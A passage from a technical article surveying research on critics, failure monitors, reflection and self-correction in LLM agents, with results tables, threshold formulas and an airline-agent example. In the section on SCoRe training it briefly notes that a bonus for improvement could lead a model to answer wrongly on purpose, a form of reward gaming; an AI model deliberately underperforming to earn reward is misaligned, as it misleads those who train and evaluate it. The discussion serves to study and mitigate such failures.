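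The tasks came from three sets. HotPotQA questions require facts from several documents, GAIA tasks involve web research and the use of other tools, and ALFWorld tasks take place in a simulated household. The last column gives the lowest and highest success rates among the four versions.

| Tasks | Agent | No critic | With the critic |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| HotPotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 49.7–54.7% |
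| HotPotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 66.7–70.3% |
| HotPotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 34.7–38.5% |
| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 8.9–14.5% |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 23.3–31.1% |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 12.2–16.7% |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 6.9–8.6% |
| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 13.4–15.8% |
| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 15.3–16.6% |

On HotPotQA, undoing actions on the basis of raw scores cut MiniMax's success by 26 points and left GLM's unchanged. The only improvements were on ALFWorld, where the agents nearly always failed. The largest was 2.8 points (p = 0.014). It was the best of four versions, and it is not significant after a standard correction for testing four, which requires a p-value below 0.0125.

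A larger critic did not predict better. A 14-billion-parameter critic trained with the same settings had an AUROC of 0.905, and the best of four such critics reached 0.927. Vasudev and colleagues attribute this to the narrow training data. They never let the larger critics interrupt a run, so the experiment does not show whether a frontier model would help more.

They also estimated the effect of perfect prediction by counting only interruptions of runs that had failed without the critic. On HotPotQA, this would have added 4.0 to 7.7 points. Picking the better of two complete attempts, again with perfect knowledge, would have added more, 6.7 to 11.0 points. For Qwen, interruption rescued about 18% of failed runs, while a second attempt would have rescued about 26%. For MiniMax, the figures are 11% and 31%.

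### When interruption pays

Suppose an agent without a critic fails on a share p of its tasks. The critic turns a share r of those failures into successes (the recovery rate) and a share d of the successes into failures (the disruption rate). The success rate then changes by

pr − (1 − p)d.

The critic helps if pr is greater than (1 − p)d. Moving the terms that contain p to one side gives p(r + d) > d, so the condition is

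p > d/(r + d).

With r = 0.30 and d = 0.10, the threshold is a failure rate of 0.10/0.40, or 25%. An agent that fails 15% of the time gains 0.15 × 0.30 = 4.5 points and loses 0.85 × 0.10 = 8.5, for a net loss of 4. An agent that fails half the time gains 15 points and loses 5, for a net gain of 10. The same critic can help a weak agent and harm a strong one, so a team that upgrades its model may have to remove the critic.

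In one run through the 100 HotPotQA tasks, Qwen got 58 right without the critic. The critic rescued 7 of the 42 failures (r = 0.17) and disrupted 11 of the 58 successes (d = 0.19). At those rates, the agent's failure rate must exceed a threshold of 53% for the critic to help. Qwen's failure rate was 42%, and adding the critic caused a net loss of four tasks.

The formula gives disruptions and recoveries equal weight, which may be wrong for an airline. If derailing a booking does three times as much harm as rescuing one prevents, d should be multiplied by three. This raises the threshold in the invented example from 25% to 50%.

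Teams should measure their own r and d, because the combined rates that Vasudev and colleagues published for HotPotQA and GAIA are inconsistent with the success rates they reported. Their counts for GLM imply a 72% failure rate without the critic and a gain of about 14 points with it. But their reported success rates show that GLM failed about 30% of the time on HotPotQA and 66% on GAIA, and that it gained nothing on either with the critic.

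### How an interruption derails a run

One HotPotQA question asked which star of *Roseanne* is in *Scream 2*. The agent immediately identified Laurie Metcalf. The critic flagged its first step, so the agent started a search, which the critic also flagged. The agent ran out of steps without answering. This was especially common with MiniMax, whose share of unanswered HotPotQA questions rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

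Vasudev and colleagues report that every disruption they analysed occurred in the first two steps of a run that would otherwise have succeeded. They recommend that critics stay silent during those steps. Making the critic wait until after step 5 reduced the harm to Qwen's performance on HotPotQA. Qwen scored 53% with the delay, 51% when the critic could interrupt at any time, and 57% with no critic. On ALFWorld, the same delay eliminated the gain from using a critic. A waiting period is a simple precaution, but its length has to suit the task.

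### What the critic had learned to predict

Interrupting Qwen at random, as often as the critic did, gave 49% on HotPotQA, compared with 51% with the critic, so the critic's accuracy brought almost no benefit over random timing. Vasudev and colleagues conclude that the interruption itself causes most of the damage. Another possible reason is that the critic had learned to recognise hard tasks, which would give it a high AUROC even if it could not tell when a particular run was going wrong. Its 1,372 test samples came from only 21 tasks.

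*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two programming tasks. An agent tried each task ten times, solving the first in nine runs and the second in one. A predictor that always gives the first task a failure score of 0.1 and the second 0.9 has an AUROC of 0.90 across the 20 runs. But it gives all ten runs of a task the same score, so it cannot identify the one that will turn out differently from the other nine.

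Among runs of the same task by the same model, early predictors had an AUROC of about 0.50 to 0.55. In simulations with a fixed token budget, stopping doubtful runs early was worthwhile only when the AUROC reached about 0.84 to 0.93. Prediction improved later in a run and was easier for weak agents, but it was no better than chance for the two strongest of 17 models. The simulations tested only stopping a run, so a critic that advises the agent might need a different level of accuracy.

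Shi and Assunção (2026), in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, found the same problem in runs by seven recent models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. A score based only on how often other models failed an issue had an AUROC of 0.92, compared with about 0.62 for predictors based on the agent's work. Adding these predictors to information about the issue and the model gave no measurable improvement.

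If the task is too hard, the agent should stop or ask a person. If the model is too weak, a stronger one should take over. A retry makes sense only if the model can do the task but the attempt happened to go badly. Shi and Assunção found that the alarms did not distinguish these cases, so a developer can only partly rely on an alarm to choose a response.

How much work the agent keeps after an interruption also matters. *Continue or Restart?* (2026) describes a test from *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) in which a monitor stopped doubtful coding runs and the agent tried again. *Continue or Restart?* reports that starting from nothing raised success only from 66.6% to 66.8%, but giving the new attempt the earlier code edits raised it to 71.8%. The monitor's target in this test was to stop at most 25% of the runs that would have succeeded, so keeping the edits may have reduced the harm from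 those false alarms.

### What a 50-task pilot can show

Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks before deployment. The team runs each task with and without the critic, counts recoveries and disruptions, and calculates p, r and d. It deploys the critic only if p exceeds the threshold by a safety margin.

In the 50-task ALFWorld pilot, Qwen failed about 89% of the time, with a recovery rate (r) of about 12% and a disruption rate (d) of about 56%. Its failure rate was above the resulting threshold of 82%, which correctly predicted a gain on the full set of 202 tasks. The rates match 16 recoveries among 134 failures and 9 disruptions among 16 successes, which would be three runs of the 50 tasks. With so few successes, the true disruption rate could plausibly be anywhere from 33% to 77%. If the recovery rate is 12%, the threshold would then be between about 73% and 87%, and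 uncertainty about the recovery rate widens that range.

Within a pilot, the calculation only shows whether more tasks succeeded with the critic, because p exceeds d/(r + d) exactly when there are more recoveries than disruptions. Measuring r and d separately helps predict what would happen at a different failure rate, but only if r and d stay the same. Qwen's disruption rate was 19% in the HotPotQA run and 56% in the ALFWorld pilot.

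The pilot is least informative for fairly good agents. If an agent fails one task in five, 50 tasks contain about ten failures from which to estimate r. Three recoveries would give an estimate of 30%, but the true rate could plausibly be between 11% and 60%. If d is 10%, the threshold could then be anywhere from 14% to 48%, a range that includes the agent's 20% failure rate.

Suppose the true rates are r = 0.30 and d = 0.10. The critic then lowers this agent's success rate by 2 points, but about 27% of 50-task pilots would show more recoveries than disruptions. A team would need about 1,400 tasks for a 2-point loss to be twice its standard error. A 50-task pilot is still worth running to catch very large losses, since one like MiniMax's 26 points would mean about 13 fewer successes.

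Some apparent recoveries also have nothing to do with the critic. In repeated runs by two older Llama models, Shi and Assunção attributed 42% of the variation in outcomes to differences between attempts by the same model at the same issue. If an agent has an 80% chance of success on every task and a team runs it twice without a critic, 80% of the first run's failures will seem to recover and 20% of its successes will seem disrupted. The two effects cancel out on average, but they make r and d meaningless as measures of the critic. A team can correct for this by running the agent twice without the critic and measuring how much the results change.

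### Choosing among finished attempts

A critic can avoid disrupting a run by waiting until several attempts have finished, then scoring them and picking the best. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, built such a critic for OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. They trained it on about 150,000 pieces of work from real use. A language model had noted signs of trouble in all of these, such as insufficient testing or a frustrated user, and for about 4% the researchers also knew how much of the agent's code survived in the final version.

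The researchers tested the critic on eight attempts at each SWE-bench Verified issue, four by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and four by Claude Opus 4.5. On the 148 issues where some attempts succeeded and others failed, the critic chose a correct attempt 73.8% of the time, compared with 57.9% for a random choice. Over all 500 issues, the gain is about 4.7 points and requires eight attempts per issue.

Much of that gain may come from the critic telling the two models apart. When it chose among four attempts, the critic beat a random choice by 14.8 points if the attempts came from both models, but by only 3.9 points if they all came from Sonnet and 2.6 if they all came from Opus. An airline or software team that uses one model should expect gains closer to the smaller figures.

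The critic's accuracy depended heavily on its training data. A version trained only on benchmark tasks chose correctly 45.6% of the time, worse than picking at random. When the critic accepted the first attempt it scored above 0.5, the reported gain was 17.7 points, with an average of 1.35 attempts. But the version that chose worse than random also gained 12.9 points by this measure, so the 17.7-point gain is probably weak evidence of the critic's judgement.

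Unlike the systems in these experiments, the OpenHands product calculates scores during the run but requests revisions only after the agent says it has finished, according to its documentation. It requests them if the predicted chance of success is below 60%, or if the critic's confidence in a particular problem is above 75%. The feature is experimental and revision is off by default; when it is turned on, the default limit is three rounds. Waiting until the agent has finished avoids mid-run interruptions, but the agent could still spoil finished work while revising it, and the tests of choosing among attempts did not measure that risk.

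A critic can choose among several attempts only if the unused ones do no harm. A coding agent can work on eight copies of a program, but an airline agent can't cancel and rebook the same ticket eight times. It could instead prepare several itineraries and let a critic choose one before the customer sees it.

### Waiting until the agent is stuck

A critic can also hold back until progress stops. In *ReflexGrad* (Kadu and Krishnan, 2025), a model scores every step from 0 to 10 for progress towards the goal. Every three steps, the system makes small changes to the agent's written instructions. If five scores in a row are below 4, it does something more drastic:

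1. A separate prompt asks what caused the failure, using the last five steps.
2. The model writes a new plan with one to three subgoals.
3. The agent follows that plan for five steps, during which the system makes no other changes.

In one example, an agent kept trying to heat a tomato on a stove, which the simulated household doesn't allow. After a run of low scores, the diagnosis was that it needed a microwave, and the agent finished the task. A single good score prevents an intervention, and the rule can't trigger one in the first few steps, when Vasudev's critic caused harm.

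On 134 ALFWorld tasks, the full system raised GPT-5's success rate from 46.3% to 88.1% and Qwen-3-8B's from 35.1% to 75.4%. The small regular changes alone raised the rates to 69.4% and 61.2%, more than half of each gain, and the stall-triggered diagnosis added another 19 points for GPT-5 and 14 for Qwen. The researchers did not try the diagnosis at fixed or random times, so the experiment shows that it helped but not that a stall is the best time to run it.

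The system also needed many model calls, about 100 per task with Qwen. A simpler method called ReflAct, which has the agent reflect on its state and goal as it works, scored 80.6% with about ten calls and one worked example in its prompt. Of 33 tasks that the full system failed in one run, 21 failed because the agent didn't know which appliance to use. A team that can supply that knowledge in the prompt should do so before building a recovery system.

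*AgentCollab* (2026) switches to a larger model when a run stalls. A small model does most of the steps and reports whether it is making progress. If it reports that it isn't, the larger model takes over for a limited number of steps. This takes little compute, but it relies on the small model to detect that it is stuck, which Li and colleagues' executors rarely did.

### Cheap monitors and exact checks

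Scoring every step with a language model can cost more than the agent itself. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, built a statistical monitor that takes less than a millisecond per step. It learns from successful runs to predict measurements of the next step, such as its wording, the tool used and any errors. At each step t, it measures its surprise qₜ, meaning how far the prediction was off, and updates a running total:

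Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + z(qₜ) − κ)

Here z is the surprise on a standard scale, and κ is an allowance for normal variation. An alarm goes off when the total passes a limit set from successful runs. Several slightly odd steps can together trigger the alarm, even though a single odd step may not.

The monitor caught 48% to 100% of runs in which the agent repeated itself, depending on the data set, but at most 20% of runs in which the agent had received the wrong document. It also has to be recalibrated for each model. When Dubey calibrated it on a Qwen model and moved it to a Llama model, it raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tried the released monitor on coding tasks. Its AUROC stayed close to chance, between 0.44 and 0.55, for the first thirty steps, even when they pooled runs from different tasks.

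Dubey got better results from ordinary programs that recalculated a total from the tool results or confirmed that the agent had made every required call. On the same runs, these checks caught 96% of failures and raised no false alarms on 63 correct runs, while the statistical monitor caught 54% and raised false alarms on 17%. On 120 new runs, the checks caught 93% of failures, again with no false alarms. Such checks were possible because the tasks had clear arithmetic and known required steps.

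### What to tell the agent

When a check failed, Dubey returned the agent to the last step at which it had gathered facts and let it continue. A fresh attempt with no feedback recovered 16% of 55 failed runs. A general instruction to check the work recovered 36%, as did giving the agent the details of the error, often including the right answer. Naming the failed check recovered 45%. The differences between the three kinds of feedback are too small to rank them, but naming the failed check clearly beat a fresh attempt with no feedback.

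Over all 120 runs, that method raised success from 52% to 73% and broke no correct run. With d at zero, the threshold d/(r + d) is also zero, so this kind of interruption helps at any failure rate. For the airline, a program could compare the fare the agent quoted with the one in the booking system and report only that they don't match. It would have to do this before the agent cancels anything.

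Detailed feedback from a language model is less dependable, because the details may be wrong. When Vasudev and colleagues replaced their standard warning with an explanation written by the agent's own model, Qwen's HotPotQA score rose from 49.7% to 54.0%, still below the 57.0% it reached with no critic. MiniMax's score fell from 36.7% to 24.7%.

*Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested a critic that checks an agent's tool calls for unsupported values. The critic wrongly blocked 9.4% of calls when it gave a generic objection and 2.9% when it described the specific problem. With the specific feedback, the agent completed 22.1% of its tasks. On unfamiliar kinds of task, it completed only about 2% whatever feedback it got.

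At least one report describes a learned critic that helped during coding runs. In the blog post *The Critic Engineering Playbook*, Vaughan describes work by Gandhi and colleagues in which a critic with 8 billion parameters raised success on SWE-bench Verified by 3.8 to 5.2 points across three agents. They trained it on advice from the much stronger Claude Opus 4.6, and short advice about strategy worked better than detailed instructions for the next action. One of the agents solved only 20.8% of the issues without the critic, so the critic had far more failing runs to rescue than successful ones to disrupt.

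## Making reflection change what the agent does

Dubey's agents recovered more runs when they knew which check had failed. Often no such check exists, and the agent has to work out what went wrong. It writes a reflection, which the scaffold adds to a later prompt. The reflection is worthwhile only if the agent then acts differently and does better. After a failed booking, the airline agent could write that it should always verify availability, but still rely on an old seat count with the next customer.

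### How Reflexion and Self-Refine work

Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, had an agent attempt the same task several times:

1. The agent attempts the task.
2. An evaluator scores the attempt. It can be a program, a comparison with the correct answer, or a language model.
3. If the attempt failed, a language model reads the record of it, the score and any earlier reflections, then writes a new reflection.
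4. The scaffold resets the task and adds the latest reflections, usually one to three, to the prompt for the next attempt.

In one household task, the agent had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It found both on desk 1, took the mug, went to look for a lamp elsewhere, and failed. In its reflection, it noted that the lamp was on desk 1 and decided it should have looked for the lamp before the mug. On the second attempt, it went straight to desk 1, took the mug and switched on the lamp. It still picked up the mug first, so knowing the lamp's location probably helped more than the advice about the order. Knowing the location was useful only because the second attempt took place in the same room.

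Self-Refine, also from 2023, uses one model to write a draft, give feedback on it in a second call, and rewrite it in a third. The model then repeats the cycle without a reset. The method suits writing tasks with a stated aim, such as making a text more positive. All the feedback comes from the model itself, not a separate evaluator, so this is intrinsic self-critique.

### Which gains relied on outside signals

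Reflexion's best-known results all used some signal from outside the model's own judgement:

| Tasks | Model | Signal that an attempt had failed | Without Reflexion | With Reflexion |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| 134 household tasks | GPT-3 | A rule that detects repeated actions or more than 30 actions | about 75% | 97% |
| 100 Wikipedia questions | GPT-4 | Comparison with the correct answer | 39% | 51% |
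| HumanEval, Python programs | GPT-4 | Tests that the model wrote and a program ran | 80% | 91% |
| MBPP, Python programs | GPT-4 | Tests that the model wrote and a program ran | 80% | 77% |

On the Wikipedia questions, the agent retried only those that the answer key marked wrong, so its score could not fall. Still, in a version of the test that supplied the relevant passages, reflecting on the last attempt gave 8 points more than just rereading the record of it.

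The programming results depended on the quality of the tests. On MBPP, 16% of the programs that passed all the tests the model wrote were wrong, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval. This probably explains why Reflexion lowered the MBPP score.

Shinn and colleagues also tried removing each part on 50 hard Rust programming problems. GPT-4 solved 30 of them in a single try. It solved 26 with reflection but no tests, 30 with tests but no written reflection, and 34 with both. These scores are only four problems apart, so the evidence is weak, but it suggests that reflection needs a test result to work from. Without one, the agent couldn't tell when its program was already right, and it kept editing.

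Later in 2023, Jie Huang and colleagues raised the first strong objection in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. They argued that telling models to correct their reasoning using only their own judgement often failed and could lower their accuracy. Zhang, Chen and Feng (2026) note in *Behavioral Controllability of Agentic Models for Information Extraction* that Huang's group also attributed many published gains to answer keys or to better instructions in the feedback prompt.

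A hypothetical example shows how much an answer key can contribute. A model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, then revises all its answers. It corrects 20% of the wrong answers (4) but gets 10% of the right ones wrong (8), so its score falls to 76. If an answer key limits revision to the wrong answers, the same model scores 84, though it is no better at revising.

### Reflections that change nothing

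A model can also reflect repeatedly without changing its answers. *ReFlect* (Fan Huang, 2026) tested this with two 2024 models, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B. Each model attempted ten problems from each of six areas, including competition mathematics, software repair and household planning. Every three steps, the prompt had the model go through a checklist of its current state, consistency, assumptions, direction and next decision.

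Of 100 reflections by Qwen, 90 were boilerplate. In a typical one, the model found no contradictions or unsupported assumptions and continued. Only 8 identified a real problem or led to a change of course. Reflection changed the answer in one of Qwen's 60 runs, from one wrong answer to another, and in none of Llama's 60. With so few runs, the true rates could be as high as 9% for Qwen and 6% for Llama.

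Reflection led to few changes even though the answers needed correcting. With the checklist, neither model solved any of the mathematics problems. Without it, Qwen had solved one in ten and Llama two in ten. The reflections also added 30% to 60% more text, and a quarter of Llama's runs hit the length limit. Llama's result is harder to interpret because 85% of its runs contained no proper reflection.

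Fan Huang blames the design, in which one model reasons and audits itself in the same reply, but that can't be the whole explanation. In a larger experiment with the same two models, 24 other ways of checking answers, some using code tools or a second model, still missed 76% to 98% of the wrong answers.

### Comparing models with people

People often improve an answer by looking at it again, so comparing models with people on the same questions can show whether the task leaves room for improvement. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) gave crowdworkers and models the same questions, then showed them an earlier answer and let them keep or change it. The results below are for people and models reviewing their own first answers.

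The first task was to choose which of four explanations best matched a given answer to a mathematics question. The second was to guess a reviewer's 1-to-10 rating of a film from the review's text. The error is the average squared difference between the guesses and the true ratings, so lower is better.

| Reviser | Mathematics, first answer | After revision | Film rating error, first answer | After revision |
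|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| People, average | 83.0% | 88.0% | 2.43 | 2.00 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.9% | 81.5% | 1.59 | 2.06 |
| GPT-4o | 80.1% | 78.7% | 1.76 | 2.02 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 77.6% | 77.5% | 2.01 | 2.24 |
| Mistral Large | 75.0% | 74.3% | 1.76 | 1.86 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.8% | 95.3% | 1.79 | 1.94 |

The film ratings may overstate how well people revise, because people started with larger errors than Claude and had more room to improve. The mathematics task is a fairer comparison because people and Claude started at the same level, and there only the people improved.

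The wording of the prompt also caused some of the losses. It presented the earlier answer as another annotator's and asked the reviser to agree or disagree. When Tao and colleagues instead told the models to revise a film rating only if they found a specific error, the models made far fewer changes and the losses shrank but did not disappear.

The researchers also compared revision with answering again from scratch, ten times for each model. On the mathematics task, four of the five models did about equally well either way, and Claude did worse when it revised. Tao and colleagues write that no model gained significantly from revision on any task, but their results include one exception, a third task about the order of events in time, on which Claude scored 54.8% with revision and 53.0% without.

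They express the effect of revision as an information gain,

ΔI = log₂(p₂/p₁),

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of runs that give the correct answer before and after revision. A model that goes from half right to a quarter right has a gain of −1 bit. For multiple-choice questions this is just accuracy in another unit, as they acknowledge. Their larger claim is that a model cannot become more certain of the right answer by rereading its own, because the rereading adds no information from outside.

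Extra computation can help an agent even without new information. A Blocksworld problem already contains everything needed to check a plan, yet Bohnet and colleagues' model gained more than 20 points by working through its plans step by step. The prompts in Tao's experiment asked for only a one- or two-sentence comment, which left little room for this kind of computation.

The models could detect some of their mistakes. On the mathematics task, they changed wrong answers 3 to 21 times as often as right ones, but often to another wrong answer. The researchers then told the models whether each answer was wrong, without giving the right one. Picking at random from the three remaining options would have fixed 33.3% of the wrong answers. DeepSeek-R1 fixed 41.3%, Claude 37.2%, GPT-4o 33.4%, and Mistral and Llama only about 17%. Telling an agent only that a booking failed may therefore make it try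 again without helping it choose better.

Two newer models did no better at revising on their own. GPT-5-mini fell from 96.8% to 96.4% on the mathematics task, and GPT-5.2 from 84.2% to 83.1%.

### Finding, reading, revising and answering

An agent with a search tool can get new information, but it can fail at several points before it corrects its answer. Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) separated these failures in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* They recorded a wrong answer that each model had given without evidence, then put it back into the conversation as an earlier reply.

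Two open-weight models, Qwen3.5-35B and Nemotron 3 Nano, then searched a fixed collection of documents. Some runs included the earlier wrong answer and others did not, and the ranges below cover both. In separate sets of runs, the researchers either put the right page at the top of the first search results or put the decisive passage directly into the prompt.

| Stage | Qwen3.5 | Nemotron |
|---|---:|---:|
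| The right page appeared in the agent's own search results | 44% | 31–42% |
| The agent opened a decisive source | 24–32% | 8–19% |
| It opened one when the right page was listed first | 36–40% | 38–46% |
| It answered correctly with the passage in its prompt | 84–92% | 35–46% |

There were only 25 or 26 questions, so the percentages are rough, but the two agents clearly had different problems. Qwen3.5 usually answered correctly once it had the passage, so its main difficulty was finding and opening the source. Nemotron had the passage from the start in the last set of runs, but in 19 of 51 runs it kept searching until it reached its limit and gave no answer. Of its 26 readable answers, 21 were right.

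Better search alone may therefore achieve little. In a separate test on 100 questions, returning 20 results per search instead of 5 raised the share of relevant documents found by 8.6 percentage points but raised accuracy by only about half a point.

To test revision on its own, Pagadala and colleagues removed the search tool and put passages containing the answer into every prompt. They also tested two more models, Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b. A confident earlier answer lowered Nemotron's accuracy by 16.1 points, but the other three models lost at most 2 points. Most of these models could therefore abandon their own mistake when the prompt contained the right evidence.

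Pressure from the user had a larger effect. When a user insisted on the wrong answer and asked for confirmation, Nemotron lost 32.9 points and gpt-oss lost 12.6. Gpt-oss declined to answer more often than it repeated the mistake.

Suppose the airline agent has wrongly told a customer that a cancelled flight can't be refunded. A reflection about checking the policy might prompt a search, but it won't help if the agent never opens the policy page, or opens it and keeps searching. A log of the searches, opened pages and final reply would show which happened. If the agent reads the policy and still repeats its mistake, the scaffold could retry the question in a new conversation, without the earlier answer.

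### Lessons for the next task

An airline cannot repeat a booking with the same customer the way Reflexion's agents could repeat a task in the same room, so a lesson from one booking has to help with the next.

In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents use such lessons at all. They studied four systems that store experience as full records of successful runs and as short lessons that a model distils from past runs. They garbled the lessons, or replaced them with unrelated remarks such as "Art expresses human creativity and emotion" or with strings of symbols. They also shuffled the steps in the full records or swapped in records of unrelated tasks.

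Changing the lessons usually made little difference, but changing the full records often lowered success substantially. On household tasks, Qwen3-235B succeeded 78.4% of the time with the original material and 77.6% with symbols in place of the lessons, but only 47.8% when the records of example runs came from unrelated tasks. Shuffling the steps in the records of its own earlier runs lowered GPT-5.2's success from 75.4% to 47.0%. On a set of 100 Wikipedia questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 53% with its lessons intact and 47% to 56% with altered ones, but a set that small could have missed a benefit of a few points.

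One of the four systems, ReasoningBank, stores only lessons. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, removing the lessons lowered success on all four groups of web tasks, but replacing them with irrelevant text or symbols had almost no effect. Comparing only runs with and without lessons would not have shown that meaningless text produced nearly the same gain. Changing the content of the lessons had similarly little effect with Gemini 3 Pro.

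Lessons can also mislead. In one task, an agent had to list a brand's phone chargers. It followed a lesson about precise keywords and typed the brand into the search box, but never submitted the search. The page still displayed other products, so it followed a second lesson, about missing results, and told the user there were no such chargers. Without the lessons, the agent pressed Enter and found the chargers.

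ReasoningBank uses a language model to judge whether each run succeeded before it draws lessons from the run, and these judgments can be wrong. In one published example, the user wanted to know the refund for an order cancelled in 2022. The model judging the run accepted an answer about an order that the customer placed in May 2023, according to a different example in the same paper.

Agents have particular trouble learning from failure alone. In *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents tasks they had already failed three times. The agents drew lessons only from failed runs, without being told the outcome or the right answer. The ten models included Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models of several sizes, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol.

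The lessons helped agents solve some of the tasks they had failed, but rarely helped with new ones, even after 800 tasks. Some of these later successes may have been luck. An agent that solves a task 20% of the time will fail it three times in a row about half the time, and may then succeed on the fourth try without having learned anything.

The researchers read the lessons and found that many misidentified the cause of the failure. With GPT-5.6 Sol, 39% of the updates on customer-service tasks did so, compared with 44% for Qwen3.5-27B in the same system. In one lesson, "go back before a new search" had become a rule to always go back from a results page. Another was to give up troubleshooting after three failed explanations, even when repairs remained available. Even when the researchers kept only the lessons they had verified as correct, in four of five tests the results on new tasks were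 no better than with no lessons.

In tests with Qwen3.5-27B, lessons from successful runs improved performance on new tasks more than lessons from failures did, even when the agent also got the official verdict on each failure or ten extra turns to investigate it. The successful runs came from easier tasks, though, so the two sets of lessons also differed in the kind of task behind them. Together, this result and the strong effect of full records in the earlier study give the airline a reason to store a complete example of a successful rebooking after a sold-out connection, as well as a list of warnings.

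### Giving the agent something new to work with

The most dependable remedy is to run a tool or test and let the agent act on the result. Fan Huang compared several methods on 300 problems with the two 2024 models. Direct answers averaged 15.0%, Self-Refine 13.4%, and Reflexion, which received feedback from the environment, 19.2%. Under another scoring method, Reflexion's lead over direct answers shrank from about 4 points to 1.

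The larger improvement came from replacing the model's own checking with ordinary computation. A version that had the model write Python programs for the mathematics and finance problems, and then ran them, averaged 28.0%, compared with 18.3% for the best version with elaborate self-monitoring and 18.7% for a simpler version without it.

One problem was to count how many different numerators appear when certain repeating decimals are written as fractions in lowest terms. Direct answering, ReAct and Self-Refine all reached the same wrong answer through a faulty shortcut. Self-Refine could reread the shortcut repeatedly, but it did not do the count. The Python version wrote three programs, two of which went through all 9,999 fractions and printed the correct answer, and the majority vote chose it.

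The agent also needs some way to act on a good diagnosis. Zhang and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter model, openPangu-Embedded-7B, to find the data sets mentioned in research papers. While reflecting on one paper, the agent correctly recommended looking in the experiments section, but it had no tool for opening a particular section. Across all 50 papers, a fixed workflow recorded 158 data sets, an agent with simple rules for judging its work recorded 165, and adding written reflections brought the total to 168. The researchers ran each version once and did not check whether the extra records were correct, so the increase from 165 to 168 is not evidence that written reflection helped.

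### Forcing a structure on the reflection

One possible fix for vague free-text reflections is to make the model name a specific kind of error. Zhou (2026) tried this in *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing*, using Qwen3-8B on 100 difficult Wikipedia questions. After each failed attempt, the model had to choose one of five error types and write a rule for correcting it. The program blocked any output that did not fit this form.

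Accuracy fell from 50% with free-text reflections to 38% with the form. The model answered 11 questions correctly only with the form and 23 only with free text, a difference that narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.059). In 96 of the 100 first diagnoses, the model attributed the failure to the format of its answer, and on 58 questions it repeated that diagnosis on every attempt. Some of these diagnoses may have been right, because the scoring used strict text matching and could reject a correct answer over its wording. But the model seldom examined whether it had read the wrong passage or drawn the wrong conclusion.

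Structure helped in Bohnet and colleagues' tests, where the critic had to write out the state after each action, which made it check each step. Zhou's form required only a label and a rule, which a model can fill in without rereading anything. For the airline, a more useful form would have fields for the failed step, the fact it depended on, and the time of the last lookup. The scaffold could then repeat the lookup itself.

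### Training the second attempt

Developers can also train a model to revise well. SCoRe, a reinforcement-learning method from 2024, has a model answer a question and then revise its answer without learning whether the first one was right. Simply rewarding correct final answers can teach the model to give its best answer first and then repeat it. SCoRe therefore adds a bonus for improvement. If r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a correct first and second answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward for the second attempt is

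r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁),

where α sets the size of the bonus. With α = 2, repairing a wrong answer earns 3, keeping a right one earns 1, leaving a wrong one earns 0, and spoiling a right one costs 2. This bonus alone could encourage the model to get the first answer wrong on purpose, so the training also rewards correct first answers and penalises the model for moving too far from its original behaviour.

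Stepwise Think-Critique (December 2025) trains a single model to alternate between a step of reasoning and a critique of that step. The training rewards correct answers and critiques that correctly judge whether the work was right. Like SCoRe, it mainly concerns problems whose answers a program can grade, which are easier to train on than an agent's dealings with a customer.

An ordinary reward can show that an agent's run went badly, but not which recovery would have worked. *Agent-Reflex* (2026) addresses this by comparing runs in which different models faced the same task and the same disturbance, and one succeeded where another failed. The method turns the differences into written recovery skills, then uses these to train the agent. The airline could build similar pairs from simulated bookings in which a flight sells out after the customer agrees to it. This would also fit Singh and colleagues'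 finding that training in changed environments helped agents cope with unfamiliar changes.

### Replacing the reflection with irrelevant text

A team can adapt the test from Zhao, Wang and colleagues to find out whether its agent uses its reflections. The team needs tasks whose results a program or person can grade, and a copy of the booking system in which mistakes harm nobody.

1. Run the agent until it has written a reflection, and save the state of the task.
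2. Continue from that state with the real reflection in the prompt.
3. Go back to the saved state and continue with irrelevant text of the same length, in the same place and under the same heading. A reflection from an unrelated task works well because it has a similar tone.
4. Go back again and continue with no reflection.
5. Compare the agent's next actions and its final results.

If the real reflection does better than the irrelevant text, its content matters. If both do equally well, and better than no reflection, the benefit comes from the heading or the extra text, and a fixed sentence might work as well without another model call. If all three do equally well, the team can drop the reflection. If the irrelevant text does best, the reflections are probably misleading the agent.

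An effect can appear in the agent's next actions before it appears in the success rate, but those actions also vary by chance, so the team should run the version with the real reflection twice. If the next action differs in 30% of cases between the real and irrelevant texts, and in 28% between two runs with the same reflection, the content is having little effect. With a reasoning model, the program should also remove from every version any hidden reasoning that came before the reflection, since the agent may already have chosen its next step there.

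Small tests can be misleading here too. Suppose that, out of 200 tasks, 30 succeed only with the real reflection and 18 only with the irrelevant text. The net gain is 12 tasks, or 6 percentage points, with a standard error of about √(30 + 18), or 7 tasks, so it could be due to chance. With 800 tasks and the same rates, the gain would be 48 tasks with a standard error of about 14, which is much stronger evidence.

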